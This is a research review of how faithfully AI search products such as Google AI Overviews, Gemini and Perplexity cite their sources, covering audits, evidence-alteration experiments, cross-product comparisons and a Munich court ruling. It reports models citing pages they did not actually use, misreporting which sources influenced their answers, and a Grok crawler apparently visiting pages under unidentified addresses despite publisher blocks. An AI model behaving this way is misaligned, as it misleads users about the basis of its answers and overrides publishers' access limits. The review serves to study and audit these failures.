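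GPT-4.1, the grader, agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another, but that comparison used only general criteria that apply to many questions. In this audit, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the grader's accuracy on those is uncertain. Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the top five search results or any rival product in the same way, so their scores do not show whether a patient would do better elsewhere.

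In a 2025 audit, Hu and colleagues partially checked accuracy without relying on an AI grader. People compared the Overview with the featured snippet on the 322 results pages that showed both, and judged them inconsistent in about a third of cases. Most often the two gave different numbers, such as for how long baby acne lasts. In these inconsistent cases, at least one of the two was incomplete or wrong, though not necessarily the Overview. The audit also found that only 11% of Overviews suggested consulting a medical professional, although Google says that many of its health Overviews include such advice.

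Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between an Overview's support rate and its score for the accuracy and completeness of its medical answer, although they had expected better-supported Overviews to score higher. Overviews without sources scored 40.4% and those with sources 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cited pages may therefore often have had little effect on what the model wrote.

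## Whether the answer came from the pages it cites

A citation can be unfaithful even when the cited page fully supports the statement, because the model may have written the statement from what it learned in training rather than from the page.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin". One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises its nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took the answer from it, but unfaithful if the model answered from memory and then found that the document agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation, and the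 citation looks the same in both. A shallow search for agreement could even pick the nightlife document, because it contains the word "Berlin".

### Two ways to attach a citation

A system can write citations along with the text or match pages to the text afterwards. Writing them together takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this method relies on the model following the citation format precisely. The model may omit a citation or attach the wrong one, and nothing forces it to cite the page it used.

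Matching pages to an answer after it is written makes it easier to give every sentence a link, but it can produce links to pages that share a sentence's words but not its claim. Wallat and colleagues consider this method unfaithful by design, because the matching step receives no information about how the model reached its answer. Some methods partly avoid this problem by tracing a finished sentence to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as which parts of the input it gave most weight. These methods could in principle identify what the model used, but they require extra computing.

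*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using one small model. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but supplied only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the expected citations. On ALCE, a set of open questions, citing afterwards did better on both measures, with 42% for correctness and 75% of the expected citations, against 21% and 37% for citing while writing.

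The FEVER result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. Correctness combines precision and recall, and the paper defines recall almost the same way as coverage, which was 27%. If recall were also 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%. In any case, these scores measure whether the system gave the expected citations, not whether the model used those pages.

Google has said that its model composes an Overview from web results and then links to supporting pages. The May 2026 version of Google's *AI features and your website* says that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". A page found then could still influence the rest of the answer, so the wording doesn't settle whether the model used that page.

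### Changing what the page contains

Researchers can test whether an answer came from the evidence by changing the evidence and asking the question again. According to *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), rewording the evidence should not change the answer, but deleting or changing the decisive fact should. In one example, the evidence named Mara Lin as a museum's founder and gave her birthplace. When the researchers deleted the birthplace, their system replied that the evidence did not give it, whereas a system that ignored the evidence would have repeated the old answer.

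*ClashEval* (2024) measured what models do when a page contradicts their memory:

| Model | Followed a wrong page when memory was right | Kept to memory when memory was right | Followed a right page when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

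Relying on memory often made the answers more accurate, because in those cases the page was wrong. But the results also show that a model can be given a relevant page and still answer from something else. All these models are long out of date.

A more recent test found much less resistance to false evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 questions about whether a treatment worked better than an alternative, and clinical trial reports that answered them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, a different medicine, an object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The nine models they tested mostly drew the same conclusions as they had with the real names. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, the models answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the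 altered treatments than for the real ones.

Medical evidence that conflicts with a model's training can therefore still affect its answer. However, Mo and colleagues supplied reports that experts had judged sufficient to answer each question. A web search may return pages that answer only part of the question, and the model may then fill in the rest from its training.

How much a model relies on memory also depends on its training. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested a model trained with search from the beginning by editing the evidence it was given, for example changing Albert Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889. The model remembered fewer facts than comparable models but followed the supplied evidence more closely. A result for one version of Gemini may therefore not hold for the next.

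### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues altered documents to test a model's citations, rather than whether its answers depended on the documents. They put questions from past Google searches to Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to answer with citations. Then they copied a short phrase from each answer into a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the same questions again.

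When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These figures cover only the repeat answers that contained the original phrase.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

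For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9.1 to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control had little effect on these figures but a large effect on another variant, in which Khan and Bhuyan planted the phrase in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of its new answers, but it did so every time without the phrase. Wallat and colleagues tried to count only citations for the planted phrase, but their 55% is harder to interpret because they had no control.

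Both studies measured how often a planted phrase can move a citation, although they describe their results as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Even when a citation moves, the model may have used the page it originally cited. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following its instructions. A safer conclusion is that these models choose citations partly by matching words.

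van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found something similar inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run to the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers.

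Rewarding a model for correct answers may not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that had been trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two showed no detectable improvement, and the third was three percentage points worse on the web-based set. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, and the agents might behave differently when they choose their own.

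### Removing a source

Removing a source is simpler than altering it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared a model's answer with four new answers that it gave without the source. When the model had originally given the source's answer, they counted the source as influential if at most one of the new answers repeated it, and as making no difference if at least three did.

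They then compared these results with the sources the models reported relying on. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. GPT-5.5 reported relying on a source in 55% of cases where the source had changed its answer and in 23% where it had not. The sources in this test were suggestions from users, not web pages. In a smaller test with passages of text, Qwen3-8B scored 0.66, mainly because it reported relying on passages that had made no difference. Training it on the results of removal tests raised its score to between 0.77 and 0.84. Removing pages is therefore a much better way to find out which ones a model used than asking it.

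Removing a page to see whether the answer changes can also miss that page's influence. If both the ferry company and the harbour publish the crossing time, removing either page leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. A page may confirm what the model learned in training without changing the answer.

The test can overstate influence too. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed documents one at a time for a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output. But their method compares each document's effect with the median, so by design it classes about half of them as influential. It also counts changes in wording, even when the meaning stays the same. They report no overall rate of influence across their 7,405 questions.

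Repeated runs are necessary because a model can cite different pages when given the same input. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) replayed saved search sessions with GPT-5.4 and found that 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed between identical runs. They also took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, so a page's layout can affect how often a model cites it.

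### Why support and accuracy were unrelated in health Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why an Overview's citation support was almost unrelated to its score on physicians' criteria, even among shorter questions (a correlation of 0.06). All three could be partly right:

- **Answers from memory.** Gemini may rely mainly on its training, so the quality of the links has little effect on the advice.
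- **Poor sources.** The pages may be outdated or depart from medical consensus, so an Overview that follows them closely can still be wrong.
- **Links added later.** Google's system may write the advice first and then look for pages that agree with it.

The scoring may also have hidden a relationship, because Overviews lost most of their points for omissions, while a test of support covers only what an Overview includes. Errors by the two automated graders would further weaken any correlation.

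Agnoli and colleagues say that separating their explanations would require comparing Gemini's advice without retrieval with Overviews that use it. If the advice were the same, the pages would be unnecessary, but Gemini might still have used them. A fuller experiment would also control the pages and record when the model received them:

| Change or record | Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|---|
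| Change a dose on every page the model receives | The Overview keeps the old dose | Answers from memory |
| Replace the pages with ones that physicians have approved | The advice improves | Poor sources |
| Record which pages the model had when it wrote each sentence | Links lead to pages that arrived later | Links added later |

Only Google can run this experiment on its own product, because outside auditors cannot choose the pages, withhold them or see the passages that Gemini received. A website owner could still change a harmless fact on a page that an Overview cites, wait for Google to update its index, and repeat the search many times. If the Overview changed too, the page probably influenced it. If it didn't, the answer might have come from the model's training data, another page or an old copy of the page.

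Models probably differ in how much they rely on memory, since switching off search in Amani and colleagues' test made OpenAI's model less factual but not Anthropic's. Memory is a plausible source of the common health advice in Overviews, because Gemini probably saw that advice on many pages in training. It is a less plausible source of new or obscure facts.

### When a supporting link is enough

A link that supports an answer can be useful even if the model didn't get the answer from that page. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if its content supports the text. The source would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had written it. If an answer says a ferry crossing takes 40 minutes and the linked timetable gives the same time, the passenger has the evidence they need.

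An answer from the model's memory that matches the cited page may be slightly stronger evidence than one copied from the page, because the memory and the page could be independent sources. But the model may have learned the fact from that same page during training, in which case the match adds no evidence.

This defence works best for simple facts that readers check, but participants in Venkit and colleagues' 2024 study seldom opened the sources. Readers who don't open them may assume from the link that the answer is based on evidence, when the model may have generated it from its training data. Readers of legal or medical answers may also be unable to judge whether a complex document supports the claim.

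Links added after the answer can also mislead readers when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a model recommends a treatment from its training data, and the system then searches for pages that support the recommendation. It may cite one sound study in favour of the treatment and omit three against it. A reader who opened the link would see that the study supported the advice, but not that most of the evidence was against it.

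## Why differences between products have persisted

It is only partly true that some AI search engines have stayed ahead of others. The table ranks five companies' products in independent tests, where first is best and a dash means the tester left the company out. Some tests also ranked NeevaAI, Claude or Grok. The CJR row gives results instead of ranks because the Tow Center did not score every tool on the same scale.

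| Test and date | Measure | Perplexity | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | you.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, early 2023 | Citation recall | 1st of 4 | – | – | 3rd | 4th |
| Liu and colleagues, early 2023 | Citation precision | 2nd of 4 | – | – | 1st | 4th |
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2024 | Citation precision | 3rd of 3 | – | – | 2nd | 1st |
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2024 | Fewest unsupported statements | 3rd of 3 | – | – | 1st | 2nd |
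| CJR, February 2025 | Tracing excerpts to articles | 37% wrong | One fully correct answer | 67% wrong | Mostly declined | – |
| EBU, May to June 2025 | Fewest sourcing problems | Joint 1st of 4 | 4th | 3rd | Joint 1st | – |
| Rao and colleagues, 2025 research modes | Working links | – | 2nd of 2 | 1st | – | – |
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 research modes | Citation precision | 4th of 5 | 5th | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
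| Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 research modes | Fewest unsupported statements | 5th of 5 | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| Rao and colleagues, expert questions | Working links | – | 1st of 3 | 2nd | – | – |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Accuracy on the day's news | – | 1st of 4 | 4th | – | – |

No company leads in every test. Perplexity did relatively well at tracing articles and had few sourcing problems in answers about news, but it came last or next to last whenever Venkit and colleagues compared statements with web pages. In August 2025, GPT-5's research mode had the highest citation precision and Gemini's the lowest, but six months later Gemini came first on news accuracy and GPT-5 trailed the best models from three other companies.

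The Google column covers only Gemini. None of these tests ranks AI Overviews, the Google product that most people see, against a rival.

There is much better evidence that a wide gap between products has persisted than that the same product has stayed ahead. The gap between the highest and lowest citation precision was 26 points in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the audits covered four products, then three, then five, and the gap tends to be wider when more products are included. Still, there is no sign that the products are converging.

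You.com has come closest to a lasting lead, beating Microsoft and Perplexity on precision in both 2024 and 2025. But the same team ran both audits with the same 303 questions, and you.com led Microsoft by only 2.5 points in the first.

There is stronger evidence that Gemini is weak at citations. In 2025, the Tow Center, the EBU, Rao and colleagues, and Venkit and colleagues all found this weakness using different methods. All four tested versions older than Gemini 3, so Gemini may no longer have it.

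### How little the sources overlap

The products may differ partly because they retrieve different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned for 11,500 queries run in December 2025. It measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of pages they shared by the number of distinct pages in both lists combined. For example, two lists of nine pages that share three contain 15 distinct pages, so their overlap is 3/15, or 0.20.

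| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary search, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

AI Overviews and Gemini are both Google products, and each listed more than nine pages on average, but they typically had only about two in common. The repeated runs on a sample of 100 queries show that chance alone can't explain the small overlap.

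Other companies' products differ from Google's ordinary search at least as much. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked for rankings of consumer products and services, such as the most reliable smartphones, and compared the websites cited with those in Google's top ten results. Matches are easier to get this way than by comparing pages, because two different pages on one website count as a match. The overlap was 15.2% for Perplexity, 12.6% for Claude, 11.1% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. For more than half of the 1,000 queries, GPT-4o cited no website from Google's top ten.

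The engines also use different kinds of sources. In a separate set of questions about consumer electronics, social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's results but 1% of Claude's citations. Claude mostly cited independent reviews and news sites.

Engines that use different pages do not necessarily use worse ones. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues looked up credibility ratings, which existed for about half of the sources. Websites with medium or low ratings supplied 10.6% of Google's ordinary results, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Two engines can answer the same question differently because they share few sources, but neither study tested whether an engine with unusual sources made more mistakes.

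### Blocked crawlers and licences

Publishers can ask AI companies not to collect their pages through robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, but crawlers can ignore it. If blocking explains the differences between products, engines should cite restricted publishers at very different rates, and engines without access to those publishers should do worse on facts that few other websites report.

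There is strong evidence that AI search products cite publishers at different rates. One reason is that some publishers block Gemini. Websites can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers without affecting Google Search. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *Nature*, that both ordinary search and AI Overviews returned for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited. All 21 block Google-Extended.

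AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite websites that block Google-Extended, even though the block doesn't apply to Overviews. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each website's popularity and subject, and they don't know the reason. Publishers that block AI crawlers may also put more articles behind paywalls, which would leave less text for an Overview to use.

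Suzgun and colleagues wrote their news questions from BBC articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Gemini's sources are harder to trace because its API returns redirect links that hide the final address.

The BBC enforces its restrictions and has threatened Perplexity with legal action, so companies that respect those restrictions will cite the BBC less. Suzgun and colleagues think this is a likely reason for the gap but did not test it. They also mention a report by the bot-detection company DataDome, in which one request for Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of them identified as Grok.

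Access to the BBC may also have helped Grok's accuracy, which was 95.0%, ahead of Claude and GPT-5. But Claude answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, probably because other outlets had reported most of the same facts. Blocking can't explain why Claude beat GPT-5 by about five points, because GPT-5 hardly ever cited the BBC either.

Licences, by contrast, give one company access that its rivals lack. Suzgun and colleagues describe an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC material in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing agreements. But a deal does not guarantee a correct link. Perplexity cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles despite its deal with the publisher.

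### Better search or a better model?

Retrieval problems caused 71.5% of the wrong answers in the news test, but search quality doesn't necessarily explain the differences between products, because a weakness that every product shares lowers all their scores. All four companies' models made similar mistakes on Hindi questions, for example. The 71.5% also combines six models, and the oldest and weakest, GPT-4o mini, made roughly 650 of the 1,497 errors.

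Outsiders also have difficulty telling search errors from model errors. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. The search had returned a bad page, and the model had relied on it over the others.

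Experiments that change only one part of a product are more informative. In Braintrust's test, giving GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.2 the same search service cut the accuracy gap between them from 48 points to less than six. Changing the search supplier made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy. On these questions, access to a good search tool mattered much more than which company supplied it.

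Citation support seems to depend more on the model. When Onweller and colleagues changed only the model in their research agent, the share of citations whose page supported the facts was at least 38 percentage points higher with the best model than with the worst. Even with a small sample, a gap this large is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

The tools a model uses can also affect its citations. In Perplexity's own benchmark, the same Claude model scored eight points higher on citation quality with Perplexity's tools than with Anthropic's.

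Search quality and model choice are therefore the explanations that have been tested most directly. However, those tests used developer tools, and a consumer product may combine search and model differently.

### Length, number of sources and willingness to decline

Answer length does not explain the differences in the August 2025 audit, even though a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a claim that no page supports. GPT-5's research mode averaged 142 statements per report and had the fewest unsupported statements and the highest precision. Gemini's reports were the shortest, with 24 statements on average, and had the lowest precision.

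GPT-5's figures call for some caution, though. Venkit and colleagues report exactly 87.5% for its relevant statements, for the listed sources needed to support its claims, and for its citation thoroughness. The repeated figure adds to the signs of a calculation or copying error in GPT-5's results.

The number of sources explains little of the ranking by precision. YouChat listed 57 sources per report and Copilot fewer than four, yet they ranked second and third respectively. Products and modes that listed more sources tended to make fewer unsupported statements, but with only six in the comparison, this pattern could be due to chance.

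How often a model declines to answer has a clearer effect. It can change a ranking even when the model's knowledge stays the same, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA.

Products also differ in how readily they search and cite, and a tester's instructions can hide this difference. Suzgun and colleagues told every model to cite its sources. Chen and colleagues switched on web search for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it gave no links for most of their informational and shopping questions until they explicitly asked it to search. A single line in the prompt could therefore make the same model do well in one citation audit and badly in another.

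### Upgrades, customers and cost

Companies replace their models every few months, and an upgrade may improve accuracy without improving citations. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, accuracy rose after Google introduced Gemini 3, but the linked pages supported the answers less often.

One possible mechanism is that a model that learned more in training relies less on the pages it retrieves. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank well-known products such as family cars, on average 16% of the brands it listed appeared in none of the passages it had received. When they swapped two brands' names throughout the passages, well-known brands moved by 2.6 places on average and obscure ones by 4.6, which suggests that the model's training had more influence on how it ranked famous brands. But shuffling the order of the passages alone moved the brands by 2.3 and 4.2 places, which means that much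 of the movement had nothing to do with what the passages said.

Companies may deliberately put accuracy before citation support, but this is conjecture. They publish accuracy scores more often than citation scores, possibly only because accuracy is easier to measure.

Customers may also push products in different directions. you.com now sells search mainly to developers, who can test several suppliers on their own questions before choosing one. Google has to serve billions of searches a day at no charge to the user. you.com's Research API costs five cents per answer by default. At that price, AI answers to 18% of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches would cost $45 billion. Google's own cost per answer is surely far lower than that, but at this volume it still has a reason to use cheap models. Grossman and colleagues describe the model behind AI Overviews in late 2025 as a lightweight version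 of Gemini.

The evidence that spending explains the differences is mixed. GPT-5 cited far more accurately in its slower, more expensive research mode than in ordinary search, but Gemini's research mode finished last among the research modes. This explanation can't be tested properly without figures for what each company spends on an answer.

### No shared, repeated test

Some of the changes in ranking may come from the tests rather than the products. Each research team chose its own questions, graders and rules, and most ran each question once. Even small choices can affect the results. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources in pairs of AI Overviews, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to pages near the top of the list. Similarity was 0.69 when the same query was run twice, but 0.49 when the second query had a cosmetic edit, such as "what's" for "what is". When the sources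 changed more, so did the text of the Overview.

A shared test, repeated every few months with the same rules, would separate real changes from noise of this kind. It might also put pressure on the companies behind the weaker products. The nearest example is the BBC's two rounds of testing, between which Copilot's sourcing improved but Gemini's did not. That is mixed evidence that publicity makes companies improve, and there was no comparison group of untested products. A common benchmark could plausibly narrow the differences between products, but this has not been tested.

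### Readers seldom open the sources

A company has less reason to fix its citations if few customers look at them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

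The 1% figure is approximate. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see what the pages contained, so some people may have seen a different summary. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it would have missed clicks on later ones. On the other hand, it credited a click to the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results.

The difference between 8% and 15% also doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks by half. Google shows summaries mainly for questions, and someone who asks a question may need fewer websites than someone shopping for shoes. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages, apparently from the same data, so it is not a second measurement.

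Users of chat assistants check references slightly more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT had the most engagement, but people hovered over its references only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Most satisfaction scores were above 4, even for assistants with less accurate references, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

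Citations may even increase people's trust in an answer when they don't support it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. But participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

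Another experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), found a weaker effect. It compared four ways of displaying citations with a version that had none, and found only limited differences in how credible people considered the system. The display affected opinions more, and a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with claims about the topic. Whether citations raise trust probably depends on the task and the design.

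If people rarely check citations and are satisfied anyway, a product with bad citations may lose few users to one with good citations, so the gap between them can last. This inference is reasonable, but none of these studies tracked whether bad citations made people switch products.

Low click rates on the links in AI answers also give publishers less reason to let AI companies use their articles. If reputable publishers block the crawlers, the engines have fewer good pages to cite. Grossman and colleagues call for ways to share revenue so that publishers gain from being included.

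### Liability for false AI Overviews

Courts could give companies a stronger reason to check their answers. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews that had falsely linked two related publishers to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026).

The central issue in the case was a citation that did not support the text. In January 2026, someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview answered yes and described the supposed tricks. Its first source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

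Under German law, a conventional search engine normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it only points to other people's pages. The court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It held that an Overview is Google's own statement because Google's system evaluates the pages, combines them in its own words, and in this case made claims that appeared in none of them.

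Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that liability for a statement normally remains even if users could disprove it through further research. A newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate. The court added that an Overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

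The judges also held that Google "is certainly capable of verifying the content of the AI Overview against the sources", according to the translation in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Citation audits make the same comparison. The court left open whether Google has to check its text before anyone complains, which made no difference to the publishers because they had complained in February.

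The injunction allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told Reuters that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

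The Munich ruling came too late to explain the differences in earlier audits, and it would correct only some of the faults they measured. It protects people and businesses harmed by false statements, so it would not cover a true statement with an irrelevant link, and probably would not cover a wrong ferry time. The court's reasoning could apply to other companies whose systems write answers in their own words. It is less clear who would be liable when you.com supplies the pages and a customer's model writes the text, a situation the court did not have to consider.
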